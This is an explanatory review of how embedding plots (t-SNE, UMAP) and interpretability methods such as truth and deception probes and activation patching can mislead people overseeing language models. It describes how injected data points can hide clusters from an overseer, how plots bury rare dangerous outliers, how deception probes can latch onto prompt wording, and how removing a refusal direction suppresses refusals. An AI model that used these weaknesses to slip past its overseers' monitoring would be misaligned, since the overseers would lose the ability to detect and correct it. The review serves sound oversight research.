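$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad p_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i} w_{ik}}$$

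Here $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of drawing point j as a neighbour of point i. For each i the probabilities add up to 1, and the bandwidth $\sigma_i$ determines how fast they fall with distance.

The user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. If a point's probability is divided evenly among 30 others, its perplexity is 30. The algorithm adjusts each bandwidth $\sigma_i$ until every point has the chosen perplexity, so bandwidths are wider where the data are sparser. It then averages the probabilities in the two directions and divides by the number of points, n, giving $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

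From the distances $r_{ij}$ between the plotted points, t-SNE computes a second set of probabilities:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z\,(1+r_{ij}^2)}$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities of all pairs add up to 1. The function 1/(1 + r²) has a much heavier tail than the bell curve exp(−r²). At r = 3, the function is 0.1, while the bell curve is about 0.0001. Pairs with a low neighbour probability can therefore be far apart, which leaves room for points that would otherwise crowd the centre of the plot.

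Finally, t-SNE moves the plotted points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\left(\log p_{ij} - \log q_{ij}\right)$$

Gradient descent pulls a pair of points together if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and pushes them apart if it is smaller. The penalty for separating true neighbours is much larger than the penalty for placing unrelated points together. The search often starts from random positions. For the first few hundred steps, the algorithm multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant such as 12 to gather clusters quickly, which is called early exaggeration.

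*UMAP* (2018) introduced the newer method, which links each point only to its k nearest neighbours. *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) gives the weight of a link as $\exp[-(d-\rho_i)/\sigma_i]$, where d is the distance and $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. UMAP then minimizes a cross-entropy, which treats each pair separately and directly penalizes unlinked points that land close together. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) describes t-SNE and UMAP as systems of forces, in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), changing the exaggeration in t-SNE produces a range of plots that includes UMAP's.

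### The same plot for strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace several failures of t-SNE to one line of algebra. Add the same constant C to every squared distance d² in the data. Each weight in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2+C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

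The first factor on the right is the same for every j, so it cancels between the numerator and every term of the denominator. The neighbour probabilities therefore stay the same, and so do t-SNE's possible outputs, because t-SNE uses nothing else from the data. Multiplying all distances by a constant also has no effect, because the bandwidths scale by the same factor.

For any set of points and any positive constant C, there is another set whose squared pairwise distances are all larger by exactly C. We can build it by giving each point a new axis of its own and moving the point √(C/2) along that axis. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) on two new axes, which adds C to their squared distance.

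Adding the same constant to every squared distance can make clusters much less distinct. Suppose there are two clusters of 20 points, with every distance equal to 1 within a cluster and 3 between clusters. The silhouette score measures how distinct clusters are. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracts the average distance within the point's own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. The average over all points is close to 1 for very distinct clusters and 0 when there is no separation. Here it is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10 within a cluster and about 10.4 between clusters, which lowers the score to about 0.04.

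| | Original data | After adding 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.39 |
| Silhouette score of the data | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Best t-SNE plot at perplexity 30 | Two dots, 2.1 apart | Two dots, 2.1 apart |

In this example, t-SNE can match the probabilities perfectly by putting each cluster on a single dot. The plot then has a silhouette score of 1 for both data sets. In the second data set, however, a point is only 4 per cent farther from the other cluster than from its own, so an error of a few per cent in the distances could make the other cluster look closer.

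Bergam and colleagues prove that any data set with a well-defined silhouette score, a measure of cluster separation, has "impostors" with the same possible t-SNE outputs as the original. An impostor's score can be any chosen fraction, between 0 and 1, of the original's. They built an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed coordinates that fit the new distances. The two t-SNE plots were almost impossible to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker.

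Many people reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, after which the outputs no longer match exactly. But in tests on two clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots for data sets with very different cluster strengths. UMAP has a related weakness. Adding a constant to the unsquared distances leaves its weights unchanged, because it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and their impostor, some clusters moved but the overall picture stayed the same.

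The impostor's clusters partly reflect the data, since every point keeps the same neighbours in the same order. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful. Independent noise of size s in each of D dimensions adds about 2Ds² to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely ignores it. When Bergam and colleagues plotted two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimensions increased, but the plot hardly changed. Ignoring the constant cleans the data if the constant comes from noise, but exaggerates the clusters if it comes from real differences between individual points. The plot looks the same in both cases, so a reader may take a wide gap for a large difference, as critics feared with a UMAP figure of genomes from the All of Us research programme.

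### Small changes that redraw the plot

The same algebra makes t-SNE unstable. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any two plots of n points that t-SNE can produce, however different, there are two data sets, one for each plot, whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. The proof starts from data that produce the two plots, then shrinks the distances and adds a constant until all distances in both sets are nearly 1. In a demonstration with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changing the squared distances by at most 1 per cent produced strikingly different plots. UMAP was extremely unstable on the same data.

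Such small differences matter because of how t-SNE sets its bandwidths. To give each of 200 nearly equidistant points a perplexity of 30, it has to shrink the bandwidths until differences of 1 per cent decide which points count as neighbours. If the distances are exactly equal, no bandwidth can produce that perplexity, because all the probabilities are the same. Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the best match in a plane then puts every point on one spot. They find nearly the same collapse for random points on a high-dimensional sphere when all bandwidths are fixed at the same value. Real high-dimensional data often have nearly equal distances, so the instability isn't confined to artificial examples.

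One data set can also have many possible plots. The instability theorem concerns arrangements where the gradient is zero, and a given run may not reach any particular one of them. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, construct infinitely many such arrangements for data that look the same in every direction, though their main theorem relies on two unproved conjectures. Some of the arrangements show clusters that the data don't contain. Choosing the run with the lowest divergence doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a lower value can go with a worse picture of the clusters. When Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, ran t-SNE with the standard settings on a line in three dimensions, the random start tangled the line and the later steps couldn't untangle it. This is one reason to show several runs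 side by side.

Adding a single point to a dataset can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-curve clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. After they added one point at the mean of the data, t-SNE no longer separated them. PCA showed both clusters before and after.

The added point has such a large effect because it is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. In 2,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, two points from the same cluster are about √4,000, or 63, apart. Each is only about √2,000, or 45, from the cluster's centre and, unless the clusters are very far apart, only slightly farther from the mean of all the data, where the new point lies. The new point therefore takes up much of the other points' neighbour probability, and t-SNE draws them towards it.

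In t-SNE, a perplexity of 1 assigns all of a point's probability to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that at this setting, adding one point can make data with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from data with no clusters. In experiments with up to 5,000 points, adding one point still broke up the clusters at ordinary perplexities. Adding one point affected UMAP less, but adding several could change its clusters considerably.

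Added data can also distort plots of a language model's representations. Bergam and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to turn each of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into a list of 1,024 numbers. They then added 220 artificial points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles. These points could halve the original articles' silhouette score, a measure of how well clusters are separated, in the t-SNE plot. Anyone who can add data to a plot may be able to hide a grouping that an overseer would otherwise notice.

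### Where the outliers go

Embedding plots can also hide the unusual points that people need to see when they look for rare bad behaviour. Suppose an overseer plots the activations for 10,000 of a model's answers, five of which come from an unusual and dangerous process. Even if those five activations lie far from the rest in the original space, a t-SNE plot may place them at the edge of an ordinary cluster instead of showing them as isolated dots, so the overseer would have no reason to read the corresponding answers.

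Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the gap between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that in a large t-SNE plot this ratio can't exceed about 3.27, whatever the data. A point a million diameters away from everything else could appear no more than about three diameters away in the plot.

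The limit comes from a difference between the two sets of probabilities. In the data, each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, however far away its neighbours are. After averaging, every point therefore has a total probability of at least 1/(2n). In the plot, the total for a point at distance γ from a group of diameter β is at most about

$$\frac{1+\beta^2}{n\,(1+\gamma^2)}$$

when n is large. This shrinks towards zero as the point moves away. Once it is far enough below 1/(2n), attraction exceeds repulsion and the gradient pulls the point back.

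In practice the effect was much stronger than the theorem requires. In Bergam and colleagues' t-SNE plots, outliers seldom had a ratio above 0.2, and some landed among the other points. PCA roughly preserved the ratio. UMAP also suppressed outliers and tended to place them deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did.

One of the paper's tests used 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The plots showed a sample of 5,050 that included 50 frauds. By the paper's definition, all the frauds were outliers in the full data. PCA kept most of them apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. But PCA isn't always the better choice. In a test that added as many as 100 outliers to data with two clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA plot, but t-SNE still showed the clusters. With the news articles, adding 1,100 distant points did not degrade the clusters in the t-SNE plot. An analyst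 who wants to see the main groups may welcome t-SNE's behavior, but an overseer looking for the outliers would miss them.

Perplexity also causes problems for small groups. Each of the five dangerous answers has only four others like it, and four neighbours can't provide a perplexity above 4. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE therefore widens the bandwidth until ordinary answers count as neighbours too. It then pulls the group towards the ordinary data, however distinct the group is. A lower perplexity might help, but the overseer would need to know roughly how small the group is. It is easier to compute each point's distance to its nearest neighbours in the full space and sort the points by that distance, largest first. An isolated group of this size would appear near the top, provided the number of neighbours is larger than the group.

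### Neighbours lost in two dimensions

A better algorithm could fix some of these faults, but no algorithm can preserve all neighbourhoods. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) describes data as a graph that links every pair of neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if, for some distance r, all linked pairs are less than r apart and all other pairs are at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover the links exactly by measuring distances. A smaller α allows some unlinked pairs to be closer together than some linked pairs.

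A small example shows why a plane can have too little room for a point's neighbours. Suppose one point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other, and α = 1. All six must lie within r of the central point but more than r from one another. Any two must then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and six such angles don't fit into 360 degrees. Adding dimensions lets more points fit around the centre, but the number is always finite.

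Snoeck and colleagues prove that for any α between 0 and 2, at least a share $1-2^{-n/5}$ of all graphs on n points (for n above 82) need a dimension of at least

$$\frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

The bound grows with the number of points, n, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for almost all large graphs. It also covers curved and otherwise unusual spaces, and this generality makes it weak at practical sizes. With α = 1, it rules out a flat plane only above about a million points. For ordinary flat space and α = 1, a much stronger bound requires about n/15 dimensions, or more than 660 for 10,000 points.

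"Almost all graphs" includes many that look nothing like real data. In a typical random graph of 10,000 points, each point has about 5,000 neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues prove a similar result for graphs with a small, fixed number of neighbours per point. In these graphs, a point's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other, so the six-neighbour problem arises almost everywhere. In real data, a point's neighbours often are neighbours of each other, and some data lie near a two-dimensional sheet. Even in a random model of clustered data, though, the required dimension typically grows with log n, unless α is at most 1 and all points in a cluster are neighbours. The theorem therefore shows that no plotting method is faithful for every data set, but the loss in a particular plot has to be measured.

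Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured how well t-SNE and UMAP plots of several sets of cells preserved neighbours and distances. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene data with its 30 nearest in the plot. On average, more than 70% of the cells in the combined list appeared in only one of the two lists, so at most 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same on average. They also ranked cell types by their distance from each other. The correlation between the rankings in the plot and in the full data was at most 0.4.

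Distances changed even more. Chari and Pachter found groups of cells that were all about equally far apart in the full data. In the plots, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest, both in these groups and in groups of near neighbours, was 4 to 200 times what it was in the full data. Some increase is unavoidable. By a packing argument, any plot that puts 10,000 equally distant points on separate spots must make the largest distance between them at least 99 times the smallest.

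These distortions can lead to a wrong conclusion. Chari and Pachter compared two methods for merging cell data from different laboratory techniques. In the full data, both methods mixed the cells about equally well, but UMAP showed one result as well mixed and the other as unmixed. In another test, they fitted UMAP to real cells and used it to place uniformly random points on the same map. The random points formed a structure like that of the cells. An overseer who places new activations on an existing map could likewise see familiar groups in data that have none.

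A plot that matches a clustering algorithm's output may not be independent evidence that the clusters are real. Chari and Pachter point out that common software builds the plot and the clusters from the same graph of nearest neighbours. If the graph is wrong, the same error is likely to appear in both.

### What embedding plots get right

To show how arbitrary embedding plots can be, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant was about as faithful as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures, the distances between cell types and the spread within them. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and cell types, using ten neighbours per cell in three data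 sets.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Plot neighbours indicate the right cell type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Original nearest neighbours kept in the plot | 15–40% | Under 5% |

The two rows are compatible because most of a cell's neighbours in the plot are not its nearest neighbours in the full data, but they usually belong to the same type. This is a good answer to the claim that the plots are as arbitrary as one shaped like an elephant. The cell types came from clustering in earlier studies, and this could have favoured plots that show clusters. However, Lause and colleagues got the same result with simulated cells whose true types they knew.

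Lause and colleagues also found that the plots had much higher silhouette scores than the original gene data. They think this suggests that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide and that preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase an exaggeration. Both can be right, since the plots identify cell types well but overstate how far apart they are. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a plot handles rare cases. If 1 per cent of cells belonged to a rare type and the plot misplaced all of them, up to 99 per cent of cells could still have neighbours of the right type.

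t-SNE also provably finds clusters under suitable conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that during early exaggeration, each cluster's points contract exponentially fast into a small region, whose size depends on how well the data are clustered. Their proof doesn't rule out two clusters landing on the same spot, though they argue this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) closed this gap by tracking the clusters' centres. Its theorem requires distances within each cluster to be fairly uniform. If b is the typical squared distance within a cluster, squared distances to other clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times b, where γ measures how uniform the distances are. Early exaggeration then produces, with high probability, a plot in which the distance between any two points in a cluster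 is at most half the distance from either one to any point in another cluster. For round bell-curve clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ standard deviations apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 8 standard deviations, although a typical point lies 64 from its own centre, and random projection to a plane needs a separation on the order of 64.

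This strong result guarantees only that clustered data give a clustered plot, but an overseer has the plot and wants to infer the structure of the data. Linderman and Steinerberger do say that, with suitable settings, k clusters in the plot imply k clusters in the data. However, they define clusters by neighbour probabilities, which are identical for a data set and its impostor, so an overseer can infer the right number of clusters and still not know how strong they are.

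The theorem by Arora and colleagues also excludes clusters with less than a tenth of the average number of points, so it offers no assurance about a handful of dangerous answers. It describes the plot at the end of early exaggeration, using a multiplier that grows with the number of points. Standard software uses a multiplier of 12, then continues without it. In experiments by Li and Mossel, the final plot differed significantly from the one at the end of early exaggeration. Haridas and Murray cite tests by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE failed to show the clusters in real data sets that were easy to cluster but didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

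Lause and colleagues recommend using embedding plots to form hypotheses, including ones about outlying clusters, and then checking any finding in the full data. Chari and Pachter consider the plots counterproductive even for exploration. The results on outliers suggest a compromise for overseers, who can investigate an isolated group that appears in a plot but shouldn't be reassured if none appears.

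Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, show one way to check whether the clusters in a plot are real. They simulated 1,500 data points in which two different combinations of inputs led to the same class, and trained a decision tree, a boosted set of trees and a neural network on them. A UMAP plot of the inputs showed no meaningful clusters. They then plotted explanations from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features. For all three models, the class split into two groups. They confirmed from the original inputs that these groups matched the two combinations they had built in. The decision tree's plot also contained many small clusters, which matched the tree's end points. Without that check, a reader could have mistaken them for the false clusters that UMAP is known to produce.

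## Reading a language model's activations through a few directions

Many studies of language models use simpler views of activations, which discard dimensions but don't stretch or tear the data as t-SNE and UMAP do. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models short true and false statements in fixed patterns, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". For each statement, they recorded one layer's activations at the closing full stop as a list of several thousand numbers. They subtracted the average list, applied PCA and plotted the first two components. In the models with 13 and 70 billion weights, the true and false statements formed separate groups.

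A probe goes further and reduces each list to a single score. The simplest kind uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one:

$$s(h) = (\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})\cdot h$$

Here h is the list of activations and the μs are the two averages. Other probes find the direction by training a classifier on labelled examples.

An overseer who sees such a clean split may conclude that the model "represents" truth in that layer. This is partly justified, because discarding coordinates can't separate groups that overlap in the full space, and PCA doesn't use the labels, so it is very unlikely to split true from false by chance. A trained probe does use the labels, and with thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred statements, it can find a direction that fits any labelling. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on statements it wasn't trained on.

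But the split doesn't show which property of the statements caused it. PCA shows whatever varies most, and Marks and Tegmark had built their datasets so that little varied except truth. When they used the activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

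### Truth and close association

Marks and Tegmark's plots show the problem. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-weight model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added. The two directions were opposite in earlier layers and lined up in later ones. One explanation Marks and Tegmark offer is that the activations also encode how closely the two names in each statement are associated.

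| Statement | True? | Closely associated names? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

Truth and association always agree on plain statements, so a probe trained only on those could learn either one. If it learned association, it would misclassify every negated statement.

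In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell true plain statements from false ones. The model has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each. They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well.

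The choice of layer also affects how many directions seem necessary to represent truth. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues proposed two, one that works for all statements and one that flips with negation. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, which Bürger's group had studied, each direction explained about 33 per cent of the variance related to truth. At layer 7 the flipping direction explained 38 per cent and the general one about 10, and by the middle layers the general one dominated. The two-dimensional description was accurate for layer 12, but that layer is only an intermediate stage of the network's computation.

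Probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well to statements that took several steps to check, such as a count of how many of five cities are in Germany. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions, and sometimes helped probes generalize.

Other studies disagree about how general truth directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether probes fail on negation, and suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar because 0.5 is chance level. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes mostly failed to transfer between tasks, and that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5. It calls such pairs nearly orthogonal, but in 4,096 dimensions two random directions typically have a cosine of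 about 0.01, so even 0.4 would be a strong resemblance. The failed transfers are therefore better evidence than the cosines that truth directions differ between tasks.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Without labels, an overseer can still pick a direction and read the texts that score highest along it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is an early language model whose final layer summarizes a sentence in 768 numbers, which they call neurons. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets.

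To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest scores along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

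Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The result for random directions is more damaging, because if a random direction looks as meaningful as a neuron, a clear theme among the sentences that activate a neuron most is little evidence that the neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones farthest out in any direction tend to come from the same group and share a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest group changes with the dataset. A simple linear classifier could tell the four datasets apart with high accuracy. Outliers also contributed, with the most distant 1 per cent of the Quora sentences filling 48 per cent of the top-ten places, but removing the most distant 10 per cent did not eliminate the problem.

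Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, they found such a trend for 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and common words. The trend held in all four datasets for 1.9 per cent of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce, but less than a tenth of the single-dataset figure. Someone who looked at one dataset and assumed its trends held in the other three would have been wrong about most of them.

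### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

If a few components capture what matters, a model that keeps only those components should behave like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, built such models and compared them with the originals. They first trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open. It does this with attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with lists for earlier positions (the keys). In a two-dimensional plot, the keys and queries were arranged by nesting depth, which suggested a simple explanation of how the network finds the right bracket.

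Friedman and colleagues then projected the second layer's keys and queries onto the leading components of 1,000 training sequences, discarded the rest, and ran the network. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified version matched nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket structures seen in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time. An eight-dimensional version did poorly on some cases at levels 11 and 12 that the original got right.

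Another simplification, which put all of the network's attention on the single best match, erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful to the original except on deeper nesting, where it performed slightly better. An overseer would have expected too little or too much of the network, depending on which simplification they used.

Components are ranked by how much the data vary along them, which may not match how much the network relies on them. The leading components captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions that contributed little to the variance. The network needed those distinctions for new cases but not for familiar ones, so tests on familiar data would not have revealed the omission.

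Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for tasks that need exact matching, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the new languages. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. All these networks were small, and the gaps may be a different size in a large chat model.

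### Changing an answer through a dormant pathway

Probes and plots only show that activations and concepts vary together. To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers intervene on it. In activation patching, they run the model on input A and save its activations, then run it on input B with some of the activations replaced by those from A. If the answer changes to the one for A, the replaced part seems to carry the relevant information. To patch a single direction v of length 1, they change B's activations to

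$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network with three hidden units to show how reading activations through a few directions can mislead. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Only the third unit passes the input to the output, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second is connected but is always zero.

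Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction only appears to carry the input, because the patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and adds part of it to the second, which opens a pathway that the network never uses by itself.

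Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John gives something to somebody. The right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model uses the order of the names and found no significant role for the eighth MLP layer. An MLP layer expands the activations at each position (here to 3,072 numbers), transforms them and compresses them (here to 768). At least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded space therefore can't affect the layer's output.

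Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer in the intended way. The researchers applied it to both the MLP layer and the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their results. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the patched model on average prefers the wrong name.

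| What they replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

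In the MLP layer, one direction had a large effect while the whole layer had almost none, and most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues tested both on names and sentence patterns that DAS hadn't seen, so simple overfitting doesn't explain the difference. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

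Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a sound direction can also fail the test. In the three-unit network, the third unit alone is the right answer. Yet by their calculation, removing its disconnected part leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

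That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it restores the whole effect, and the output is 5 again. Rescaling also restores the whole effect for the misleading direction, and without rescaling that direction keeps 40 per cent, twice as much as the right one. The test therefore can't be used to tell the two directions apart in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles.

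Wu and colleagues' objections about GPT-2 are more practical. They regard flipping 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, given that the model gets over 90 per cent of the sentences right. They also point out that log odds can exaggerate an effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of 50 per cent from a single component matters, because three such components together would flip the answer. In a second experiment, they found similar misleading directions for facts, such as one that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that each of those directions was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it would probably not work for others.

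When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they flipped 70 per cent of answers through the residual stream and 4 per cent through the MLP layer, close to the original results. They too concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. They disagree with the original paper about whether a direction that works through normally unused dimensions is an illusion or a true fact about distributed representations. But an overseer can use what both papers agree on, which is that the network doesn't rely on this MLP layer to track the order of the names, even though patching one direction in it shifts the answer.

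Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the answer the opposite way. By this rule, the rest of the MLP layer in the table above shifted the answer back by about 55 percentage points. The rest of the residual stream shifted it back by about 17, so even the direction that both sides accept somewhat overstates what the network does.

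DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on sentiment in film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the last state before the output. Patching the learned direction moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire state, and across six small models the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it aimed at the effect of the whole state. A large effect along a learned direction is therefore weak evidence by itself, but researchers can compare it with the effect of replacing the whole state, which requires no training.

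### Deception, refusal and personality

An overseer would most like a probe that detects lying. *Rift* (2026) trained one on a small language model's honest and false answers about history, and it scored a perfect 1.000 on answers about geography and science. In both training and testing, however, all the lies came from prompts that began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt.

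Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general probe for deception improved the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but they made that choice after seeing the results. On artificial data, they came close to this figure when they knew the type of deception in advance. The wording of the instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

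More varied training data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained more flexible probes on what it calls the most diverse set of falsehoods so far. It tested them on quite different material, including long records of AI agents at work and models that lied about a hidden goal. It reports that the probes effectively detect sabotage, and also deception that the model doesn't put into words. It describes mixed results from earlier comparisons between probes and monitors that read only a model's text. Probes did as well or better on many tasks, but in one study, access to a model's internals didn't help an automated auditor.

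In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls whether chat models refuse, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later work has confirmed that a single direction can control refusal, but a model can have many such directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of them, with up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. Zhao and colleagues, also cited in *Minionese*, separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. In some jailbreaks the refusal disappeared but the harmfulness signal remained, so an overseer who watched only the refusal direction would have missed that the model still represented the request as harmful.

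*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A direction can therefore be effective for controlling refusal in general while revealing little about why a model refused.

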